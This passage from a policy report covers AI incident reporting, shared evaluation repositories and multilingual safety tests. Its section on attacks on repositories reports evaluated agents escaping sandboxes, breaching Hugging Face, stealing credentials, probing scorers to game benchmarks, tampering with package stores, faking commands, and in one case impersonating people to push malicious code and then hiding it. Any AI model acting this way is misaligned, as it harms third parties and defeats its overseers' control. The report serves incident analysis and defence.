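Harbourside is in a different position because it may have caused the harm it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends protecting developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. The federal task force has moved in this direction. In October it warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report, but in November, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, it asked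 agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would come forward.

The objection to immunity for those who report is that it can shield negligence. Suppose Harbourside knows for six months that its chatbot reveals passengers' bookings, does nothing, and reports the flaw the day before a newspaper publishes the story. If reporting gives it immunity, a passenger whose stalker found her through the leak can't get compensation. Other companies would learn that they can postpone repairs as long as they report first.

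The effect on victims depends on whether the law protects only the report or also the conduct it describes. If the law only keeps the report out of court, the passenger can still sue using emails, logs and witnesses. She loses the report as evidence, but Harbourside might never have written it without that protection. If the law also exempts the company from liability for the conduct, she loses her case altogether. Protecting only the report therefore removes much of the reason for silence and harms victims far less, though a company may still worry that a report will lead plaintiffs to other evidence.

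A proposed federal investigations board would offer somewhat similar protection. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that under the ROOT CAUSE Act the board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. It could not enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

A legislature could also deny protection to companies that knew about a danger and ignored it, or withdraw it from those that don't fix the problem. Protection would be easiest to introduce for near misses. Wei and Heim found a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, and no victim loses a claim because no one has been hurt.

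## What shared tools offer regulators and researchers with few resources

Reporting laws mostly give a regulator information that companies have selected and written themselves. To check it, the regulator has to test models, and an office with three technical staff is unlikely to write its own tests. Neither is a university group with a small grant. Shared repositories should help both of them, provided that four things are true:

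- Good tests are expensive to build.
- Copying them is cheap.
- The recipient can run the tests and interpret the results.
- The recipient has access to the models that matter.

There is good evidence that tests are expensive. One coding benchmark in Inspect Evals took its makers more than 500 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, that work would have cost over $30,000, excluding the cost of running models on the benchmark.

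Downloading that benchmark costs almost nothing, but adapting a test to a new purpose can take a lot of work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents together. The institutes took nearly all their tasks from seven public collections, but they had to turn questions written for chatbots into instructions for agents and write many of the simulated tools by hand. They then translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into each of eight languages.

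### Access to the models

Anyone can download a model with public weights and test it, and anyone with a paid account can test most commercial models. An outsider usually can't test a model before its release, switch off its safeguards or read the developer's logs. Some models, such as the version of Claude that Mozilla used to find flaws in Firefox, never reach the general public.

Developers can give researchers access that a shared repository can't. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers work at its offices for six days. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and let them send its models far more requests than an ordinary customer could. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports what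 they found.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with legal powers to demand evidence would have less reason to worry about this, but one without them would probably be in a weaker position than METR, which developers already know and trust.

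### What a test costs to run

Developers charge for commercial models by the token, so the cost of running a test is

cost = tasks × runs of each task × tokens per run × price per token.

The table below assumes a price of $10 per million tokens. Real prices vary widely between models.

| | Short questions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 100 |
| Runs of each task | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens per run | 20,000 | 2 million |
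| Total tokens | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Cost | $500 | $10,000 |

The agent test costs 20 times as much despite having a fifth as many tasks, because an agent takes many steps and rereads much of its earlier work at each one. A small office could afford to run either test once. Checking five models every three months would cost $10,000 a year with the short questions and $200,000 with the agent tasks.

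Investigating an incident can cost much more than running a test suite. METR estimates that its researchers used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, or 40 times the cost of the agent test in the table. They used AI agents to read a huge number of very long transcripts, and also ran experiments. OpenAI provided the credits for free, but a regulator could hardly accept such a gift from a company it might have to fine. It would need money to buy the credits or a legal right to the computing.

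An office can save a lot by limiting the number of attempts and tokens it gives a model. In the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on Cybench, using an implementation that CAISI had already written. They gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, that could cost up to $10,000 per model. But the models solved hardly any more challenges after the first million tokens, and the uncertainty in their scores stopped falling after about five attempts. Five attempts with a limit of a million tokens would have cost at most $2,000 per model and produced much the same result.

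Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models. A limit that is too low could make a dangerous model look harmless, so they suggest trying several limits with a comparable model first.

Staff time is harder to save. The agent test in the table produces 500 transcripts, and reading them all at 20 minutes each would take one person more than four weeks. The joint exercise shows why somebody should read at least some of them. The institutes also used Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, and searched the transcripts for signs of faults in the test computers, such as missing files. They found these signs in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but an office that looked only at the scores might have underestimated the models' hacking ability.

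### The same test in nine languages

The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and tested whether agents behave as safely in other languages as in English. The whole project involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. The UK AI Security Institute published an account in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. The models are therefore old now, but the problems with the method probably still apply.

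The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, mostly by machine, and native speakers then corrected the translations. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Fluent speakers read what the agents had done and marked each task as a pass or a fail. Two other models marked the same answers so the institutes could compare AI judges with human ones.

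Some tasks were openly harmful requests, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page with hidden instructions, and it had to do the job without obeying them. The rest were innocent but risky, such as a request to post some messages, one of which contained a password.

These are the pass rates for seven of the nine languages:

| Language | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
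|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one did better in French and slightly better in Hindi. Most of these gaps are small for a test with 156 tasks and only one run of each. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

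The Korean team matched answers to the same task in both languages, which allows a better comparison. Of 239 matched pairs, 50 passed only in English and 9 passed only in Korean. English led by 41 pairs, or 17 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 23), which is too large a gap to be chance. Some of the gap could come from the grading, because Singapore graded the English answers and the Korean team graded the Korean ones. However, the Korean team also checked Singapore's grades.

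Individual tasks show more clearly how an English test can mislead. One task was to impersonate a phone company's staff and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu. A regulator in Hyderabad who ran only the English version would have been wrongly reassured.

### When an unsafe model passes

A high pass rate in another language doesn't always mean the model is safer. The smaller model's rate of leaking information was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, thinks this was because the model was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. It also failed more often to operate its tools. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If so, a regulator would have to repeat the test with each new model, even if the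 old one passed easily.

Translation can also break a test. For example, someone translating the ferry booking task into Telugu might write Ms Okafor's name in Telugu script in both the task and the bookings table. If the model converts her name back into the Roman alphabet before searching, it finds nothing and fails. The Telugu and Hindi teams both saw failures of this kind. These failures are slight evidence about the model's skill with tools, but they are no evidence about whether it would commit fraud.

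AI judges, which could reduce the need for human graders, did worst in some of the languages where graders are probably hardest to find. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of answers, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The highest rates were mostly for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges usually erred by being too lenient.

In Kiswahili, at least, these judges were no substitute for human graders. They disagreed with people on about 38% and 42% of answers. The agents had passed only 35% of the Kiswahili tasks, so a judge that marked every answer as a fail would have disagreed with people less often, about 35% of the time.

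The Canadian team got better results on a narrower job with a simpler tool, Granite Guardian, a small open model that detects harmful requests. It flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud requests and 96.5% of the Telugu requests about sensitive information. An office could run such a filter cheaply, but it would also need to measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100% on this test.

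### What newer institutions have done

Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise, translated the test into Kiswahili, graded the answers and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore ran the main test for everyone, so the Kenyan institute didn't have to. This is good evidence that a newer institute can contribute local knowledge to a shared test, but it doesn't show that a Kenyan regulator has used such a test to approve or restrict a product or to fine a company.

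Policy statements are even weaker evidence. Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) quotes a Brazilian official describing a national AI plan with 54 actions and heavy investment, including large AI systems for research. The plan could pay for testing, but it doesn't show that anyone in Brazil's government uses shared tests.

Incident records may be a better place for a small office to start. They require no computing or access to models, and local staff have the advantage of knowing the languages and industries involved. The page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* gives free access to records, which were numbered up to 1697 by late September 2026 and mostly cover cases that reached the news.

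Several Indian bodies have proposed a national database of AI incidents. The office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser suggested one in a January 2026 white paper. According to *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (Aryan, 2026), public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society groups would submit reports, and the government would use them to spot trends, decide whom to audit and develop a list of risks specific to India.

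*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had already set out a much more detailed design. An independent ombudsman would run the system. Regions and industries would keep their own databases, all searchable from a national one. Software would gather cases from the news, court filings and existing incident collections, so India would not have to build its records from scratch.

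People would also report incidents directly, but the ombudsman would introduce this in stages:

1. A closed group of developers, trusted organisations and whistleblowers would report first, while staff worked out the procedures.
2. Companies behind high-risk systems would then have to report.
3. Companies with less risky systems could report voluntarily.
4. Finally, any adult could report, including through WhatsApp and in regional languages.

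Raju and Ravindran object that members of the public can't fill in the forms for MITRE ATLAS and AVID, because the forms require a good understanding of how the AI system works. A WhatsApp message in Telugu would be much easier. Accepting such messages would also attract more mistaken and fake reports, as they acknowledge, and somebody would have to check them. Their design includes full-time analysts, editors and managers, as well as part-time database engineers and advisers.

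The database, which is still only a proposal, would start with one critical sector, such as healthcare or finance, and at first would only collect incidents. It would later take on monitoring and eventually regulation. This seems sensible, because a small team could learn which reports are useful before the public starts sending thousands of them.

Many countries besides India lack such a system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and similar tests. The three lower-income countries were particularly weak in technical testing, but such a small sample is weak evidence about poorer countries in general.

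### Borrowed priorities

The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. The joint exercise gives this worry some support. One of its fraud tasks involved an application for an American Social Security number, and others mentioned IBANs, the bank account numbers used mainly in Europe. An Indian regulator would learn more from a task about UPI, India's instant payment system.

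Details like these are fairly easy to replace, but choosing what to test is a bigger problem. A borrowed test of hacking skill can't show whether a welfare office's software wrongly rejects people who speak a minority language. Raju and Ravindran propose a public register of the AI systems that Indian governments use for welfare, policing, healthcare and education. Such a register would help a regulator decide what to test before it looks for tests to borrow.

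Local priorities can also create risks. Raju and Ravindran's definition of an incident includes threats to national security that lead to "anti-state activity", a phrase a government could stretch to cover criticism of itself. Their ombudsman would need to be independent in practice for the database to be trustworthy.

A borrowed test can also give a false sense of oversight. Suppose a chatbot behaves safely in 95% of English tests but would do so in only 80% of Kiswahili ones, and four fifths of its users write in Kiswahili. If users' requests resemble the tests, the chatbot will behave unsafely 17% of the time, more than three times the 5% that the regulator reports from the English tests.

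Even a perfect translation would not fully solve this problem. Elham Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at NIST, told the New Delhi conference covered by Business Standard that most of the incidents worth worrying about can't be reliably predicted before a system is in use. A regulator that spent its whole budget on pre-release tests would miss them.

Supporters of sharing have four replies, which deal with different parts of the objection.

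**Local adaptation.** The institutes' experience suggests that shared tasks can be adapted to local conditions, at least in their details. The Hindi team replaced Kenya's M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, and IBANs with UPI. Regulators and researchers with few resources can also afford to write a few new tasks, but ten tasks can show only that a problem exists, not how common it is, because a pass rate measured on ten tasks can have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

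Singapore gave the other institutes grading guides and spreadsheets that calculated the scores. The graders still disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More training could make them more consistent, but the right answer may depend on a country's laws and customs.

Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one team of graders could serve all three. In the joint exercise, however, Canada's institute handled Telugu and Singapore's handled Hindi, and India did not take part. Fluent speakers abroad can grade the language well but may know less about how fraud works in an Indian city such as Hyderabad.

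**Pooled computing.** The savings from pooled computing depend on the test. The joint exercise produced 2,808 transcripts from 156 tasks, two models and nine languages. If each run used 50,000 tokens at $10 per million, computing would cost about $1,400. If graders earned $30 an hour and spent ten minutes on each transcript, grading would cost about $14,000, so sharing graders would save far more than sharing computers. If a task used 2 million tokens, each run would cost $20 and grading it would still cost $5, so pooling computing would save more than sharing graders.

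None of these replies gives a small regulator access to a developer's offices or to a model before release. A group of regulators might get that access by negotiating together, since a company can ignore one small country more easily than ten.

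## Attacks on the repositories themselves

The more regulators and researchers rely on one shared repository, the more an attacker can gain by breaking into it. Suppose several ferry companies pool their material in a Ferry Test Library run by a small nonprofit. It holds Northfirth's 200 booking tasks, the scorers, the logs of past runs and Ines Duarte's report about the leaking chatbots. An attacker might be after any of these:

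| Target | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Test answers | Get a high score without the skill the test measures |
| Scorer code and logs of past runs | Learn what counts as a success, then fake one |
| Flaws nobody has repaired yet | Attack every product that still has them |
| Confidential reports | Expose the people who reported, or embarrass or blackmail a company |
| Software that users download | Run code on the computer of everyone who installs it |

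Tampering with the software could do the most damage. A stolen answer file spoils one test, but a harmful line of code in a popular package runs on every machine that installs it. Those machines often hold paid access keys for AI models.

### People and agents under test

Human attackers usually choose a repository because it leads to money or access. By mid-May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer had reportedly found a repository on Hugging Face that posed as a privacy tool from OpenAI. Anyone who ran its code on a Windows computer installed a program that stole their data.

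Attackers can also use AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker who wanted free use of leading AI models through Amazon's cloud. The attacker ran Cairn, the open-source tool that other attackers had used in August and September, against the AI company Perplexity for about two weeks, but Perplexity's controls blocked every attempt. At another company, the agent found a customer's access token that had been deleted from the code but remained in its saved history and still worked.

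The other kind of attack happens when a developer or institute gives an agent a test and the agent breaks into a real system while trying to pass. No person chooses the target, but such an agent has a particular reason to attack the places that store tests. The evaluator can stop the attack by switching the agent off, which the police can't do to a criminal gang, but has to notice it first.

### The breach of Hugging Face

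In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to write working attacks for known software vulnerabilities. A model proves its success by retrieving a hidden string of characters, called a flag, from the target. OpenAI ran the test with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off, in computing environments that were supposed to have no open internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages through an internal service, and they found flaws in it.

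The main events, according to OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, were:

- 8 July: Agents reached the internet through the package service. They also turned the service into a message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- 11 July: An agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data when it processed the file. Later that day agents were running their own commands on the servers.
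- 12 July: Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut them off.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected it to its own agents and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

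The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. They did some of this through a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Modal's technical chief told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the customer had left the application open so that anyone on the internet could run code in it, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

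The agents had copied passwords for much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the company's account of them is fairly mild. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously finding out what it could do, which may be a fair description of its manner.

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using the package service as a message board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests two days later, but the agents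 then found other flaws.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems exposed the breach. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disconnected its research machines from the package service. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model.

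### Answers or the scorer

Early accounts described an attempt to steal answers. Fortune wrote in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's later report also describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions.

METR, which could read the agents' private reasoning, judged that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would check each run's log and reject any flag not obtained through the assigned vulnerability. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how this check worked.

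There was no such check in OpenAI's version. The agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

METR's explanation seems better supported, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Some of the 700 may still have been after solutions. METR also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material, and its transcripts came almost entirely from 7 July onwards.

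The difference affects what a host has to protect. If agents look for answers, the Ferry Test Library can encrypt the table of correct bookings and leave everything else online. If they look for how the scorer decides, the scorer's code, settings and ordinary logs of past runs would help them too, but readers need those logs to check a score.

Secrecy may even have encouraged the break-in. If the agents had been able to read OpenAI's scorer, they would have seen that it didn't check their methods, and they would have had much less reason to search Hugging Face for clues. They would probably have cheated on the test instead, which would have made the measurement less valid but been much better for Hugging Face. One case isn't enough to show whether a public scorer is safer overall. If a public scorer had checked the logs, the agents might have looked for a way to falsify them.

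METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made a command appear to be a different one. All the examples it saw were small trials, though it may have missed better ones. A repository that accepts logs as proof of a score should therefore ask where the log was recorded, because a copy kept inside the agent's own environment is weak evidence.

The test was also partly at fault. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, in which the vulnerability couldn't be used for an attack. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and a developer runs 20,000 agents on it, 1,000 of them have no honest way to pass. Checking that tasks can be solved normally helps make scores accurate, but here it would also have been a security measure.

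### Two more cases from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

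In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer rejected the change.

On these figures, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of bounds, if no run involved both models. This rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the task prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though Mythos 5 sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed.

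AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It ended all the runs within an hour. Telling the agent to stop would probably not have been enough. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review found in October that once Mythos 5 had started the attack, the company had great trouble getting it to stop, even by telling the model that the developers were real.

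In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data. These events were closer to an attack on the organization that maintains a benchmark. All three involved a company called Trajectory Labs and took place during an outside evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

It is reassuring that FrontierMath didn't leak, though that doesn't show which protection worked. The impersonation is a reason to consider risks beyond the website. Even if a steward secures its servers, a test can leak when a contractor emails the questions to someone posing as a colleague.

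### Separating tests from answers and scorers

A steward can publish the tasks and keep the answers and scorer on a separate system, which accepts a finished attempt and returns only a score. In the ferry test, the agent would leave behind its bookings table, and a machine it never had access to would compare the table with the correct one.

The Hugging Face breach supports this, provided that the separation is real. CyberGym's files were marked private, but they were on the same platform as everything else, and the agents reached them by forging a credential with stolen Hugging Face keys. Marking files private therefore gives little protection once somebody controls the platform. The scorer also has to run where the agents can't reach it. METR describes agents planting small programs that ran when an agent submitted its work and sent information about the scoring back to the other agents.

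Keeping the flags elsewhere would have given little protection in the ExploitGym case, because agents could calculate them. The steward would also have needed to generate the flags with a secret the agents couldn't guess.

All this costs money and makes the test less convenient to use. Somebody has to keep the scoring system online, and if the steward runs out of money, the test stops working. A university group that used to download the whole test now has to wait for the steward's server.

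### Reviewing what people contribute

Human review prevented the worst outcome in AISI's case, but AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The case also suggests that maintainers shouldn't treat supportive comments as evidence, since one agent can write all of them.

Careful review takes a lot of time. If the Ferry Test Library had 120 evaluations, each changed four times a year, and a security check took four hours, the checks would take 1,920 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. The register for Inspect Evals reduces this work by having Claude read each submission for dangerous code. But the agent in AISI's test also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An AI reviewer is exposed to the same attack, so a person should probably look at any submission that requests passwords or network access,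 whatever the AI reviewer decides.

The register ties each listing to one saved version of the code, so someone who takes over an author's account can't change what users of the existing listing get. The drawback is that security fixes also have to wait for approval.

Data needs checking as well as code, and checking an upload before accepting it can be too late. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers through a dataset, which most people would consider harmless. On 13 July they also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Nobody merged it, but Hugging Face's automatic testing system ran the agents' code as soon as they proposed it. A platform therefore needs to open every upload in a sealed environment with no useful passwords and no access to the rest of the system. This makes processing slower and more expensive, particularly for a host with millions of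 files.

Scanning uploads for accidentally published credentials and revoking them would take fewer resources. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account, so the 14 credentials in a public dataset were probably important to the attack. The attacker also found a token in deleted code, which further suggests that exposed credentials were important.

### Signed releases

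A signed release carries a cryptographic signature that only the publisher's secret key can produce. The user's software checks the signature before installing anything, and rejects a file that someone has altered.

An agent at OpenAI tampered with the company's internal store of benchmark software so that a request for a trusted CyberGym component would have delivered the agent's version instead. The agent was trying to replace the target it had to attack with one it could control. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute, but a signature check would have offered direct protection against it.

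The same breach shows how signing can fail. Agents stole keys that the package service and Hugging Face used to sign access passes, then made their own passes. Those keys didn't sign software, but a release key kept on an online server could be stolen the same way. Volunteers would have to keep the key on a separate device, sign each release by hand, and have a plan in case someone loses the key.

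Signatures also don't help with a malicious contribution that a maintainer has accepted. The publisher would sign it, and every user's software would report it as genuine. The case for signed test releases is still mostly an inference, because these attacks include no example of a signature check on the benchmark software stopping an attacker.

### Keeping few sensitive reports

Suppose the Ferry Test Library receives 200 flaw reports a month and makers take three months to repair each flaw. If it keeps every report until the repair, it holds about 600 reports of unrepaired flaws. If it forwards each report and deletes its own copy after a week, it holds about 47, so a thief would get far fewer.

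The makers still have their copies, though. If ten of them hold 60 reports each, and any organisation has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% across the ten makers, compared with 2% for a single library holding all 600 reports. The expected number of stolen reports is 12 a year in both cases. But a theft from one maker exposes 60 flaws instead of 600, and 60 are easier to repair quickly. A central collection would also attract more attempts, so 2% is probably too low an estimate for it.

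The speed of the Hugging Face breach is a reason for repositories to store little sensitive material. The agents went from one server to broad control in half a day, and an organisation can't move or delete its secrets that quickly once it notices a breach. FLARE-AI's choice to store nothing by default is therefore a sensible precaution, although the published accounts don't describe anyone stealing a collection of unfixed AI flaws.

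### Limits on the test, and warning the host

Controls on the evaluator's side have the strongest support. AISI concluded that it should restrict internet access unless a test needs it, monitor runs as they happen and check that tasks have a permitted solution. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI made these changes before resuming most of its evaluations around 1 October. It had paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests for about two months, during which it learned less about new models. Tighter controls may also lower a model's score and so understate what it could do for a real attacker, who would have full internet access.

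Evaluators could also warn hosts before a test. AISI could have told GitHub that agents with open internet access would be running that week, so that GitHub could watch for them. Instead, AISI contacted GitHub afterwards, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI had no reason to warn Hugging Face, because it believed its agents couldn't get out.

Evaluators often can't know whom to warn. Irregular, which builds security tests for AI, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it invented a name for the target in one test and later learned that the name matched a real web domain. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real domain. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that agents used a public web-security service to get around limits on their internet access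 and tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government site. A warning list of benchmark hosts would have missed all of these sites.

If a host platform gets a warning for every test, its staff will soon stop reading them. A criminal could also send a false warning to make an attack look like research.

A permanent contact at each developer and host might help more than a warning before every test. Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its evidence. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. If Hugging Face's investigators had been able to send the server name to someone at OpenAI responsible for agents under test, the two companies might have made the connection several days sooner.

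## Who runs a shared repository and who may see what

Whoever runs the Ferry Test Library has to pay for its servers, decide who may read Ines Duarte's report about the leaking chatbots, and respond when Harbourside complains about an entry. A small nonprofit, a government office, a group of ferry companies or a large technology company could do this, and each would face different pressures.

### Four kinds of steward

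| Steward | Example | Independence | Continuity | Legal powers | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | UK AI Security Institute, which released Inspect | No customers to please, but ministers set its priorities | Depends on budgets and elections | Whatever the law gives it | Can handle secrets, but may scare off people who fear prosecution |
| Nonprofit | Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database (AIID) | High if no donor dominates | Often short of money | None | Good with the public, weaker with companies that fear exposure |
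| Industry consortium | Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted SAFE | Members make the rules | Lasts while members find it useful | Can only enforce its own agreements | Good among members, weaker with outsiders |
| Company | Hugging Face | The owner decides | Well funded, but someone can buy it | Can only enforce its terms of use | Depends on how it treats users and rivals |

A government steward has special powers only if a law grants them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports that developers must file, whereas the UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

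Official channels can also deter people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that the reporting form used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18–20 required fields and does not allow anonymous reports. A researcher who isn't sure her testing was legal may prefer to report elsewhere.

Stewards in their survey also differ in where they send information. CISA and MITRE ATLAS share reports with other organisations but have no route to public disclosure. AVID, AIID and AIAAIC can disclose reports publicly but have no process for coordinating with other organisations. If Duarte reported the leak only to CISA, passengers might never hear about it, and if she reported it only to AIID, they might hear about it before the chatbots' makers did. Legal form doesn't fully explain the difference, since MITRE is a nonprofit too.

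Companies will tell a consortium things they would not publish. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to share information with one another about threats and vulnerabilities. The draft SAFE scheme would extend this kind of sharing to a much larger group. But members can agree on a narrow definition of what they have to report, and outsiders can't check whether they follow it.

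Nonprofits usually have the least money, but their collections can continue when another organization takes over. McGregor built AIID with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and then he and his colleagues founded another, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to maintain it. Open code and a downloadable database make such a handover much easier.

Different kinds of organization often run a shared repository together, as a government institute, a nonprofit and a company do with Inspect Evals. This lets each do what it is good at, but the repository can suffer if any one of them runs into trouble.

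### Who pays

In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit then maintaining Inspect Evals, had a £53,000 contract with the UK AI Security Institute for the next three months. It had asked for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers to 3, but budget limits and a new requirement to pay value-added tax out of the contract left it with enough for 1.2.

Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to fill the gap and got it from individual grantmakers. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 but thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The library's upkeep therefore depended on one British contract and a few individuals, although organisations with far more money, including METR and CAISI, were using it.

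The donations raised the three-month budget to about £90,000, and the British government was still paying 59% of it. A funder with that large a share can influence which tests get repaired first, even if it never asks for a favour. A rule that no donor may provide more than a quarter of the budget would reduce this influence, but Arcadia Impact would have needed £159,000 from other donors to accept the government's full £53,000. A small repository probably can't raise that much, so publishing each donor's share is more realistic.

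AIID turned to corporate sponsors in January 2026. Trustible (2026), which sells software that helps companies manage AI risks, leads the first group. It may show AIID's records in its product and alert customers when a new incident involves a model or supplier they use. It has no say in which incidents AIID records or how the editors assess them. Trustible did not announce how much it is paying.

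These terms rule out direct interference, but a sponsor that dislikes an entry can still decline to renew. The risk depends partly on what the sponsor sells. More recorded incidents make Trustible's alerts more useful, so if it applied any pressure, it would probably push AIID to record too much. A chatbot maker would have the opposite interest, so AIID might want several years' funding from it in advance.

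### What binds Nvidia's promise

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia. Fortune (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia is evidently paying more for the platform's position in the AI industry than for its current revenue.

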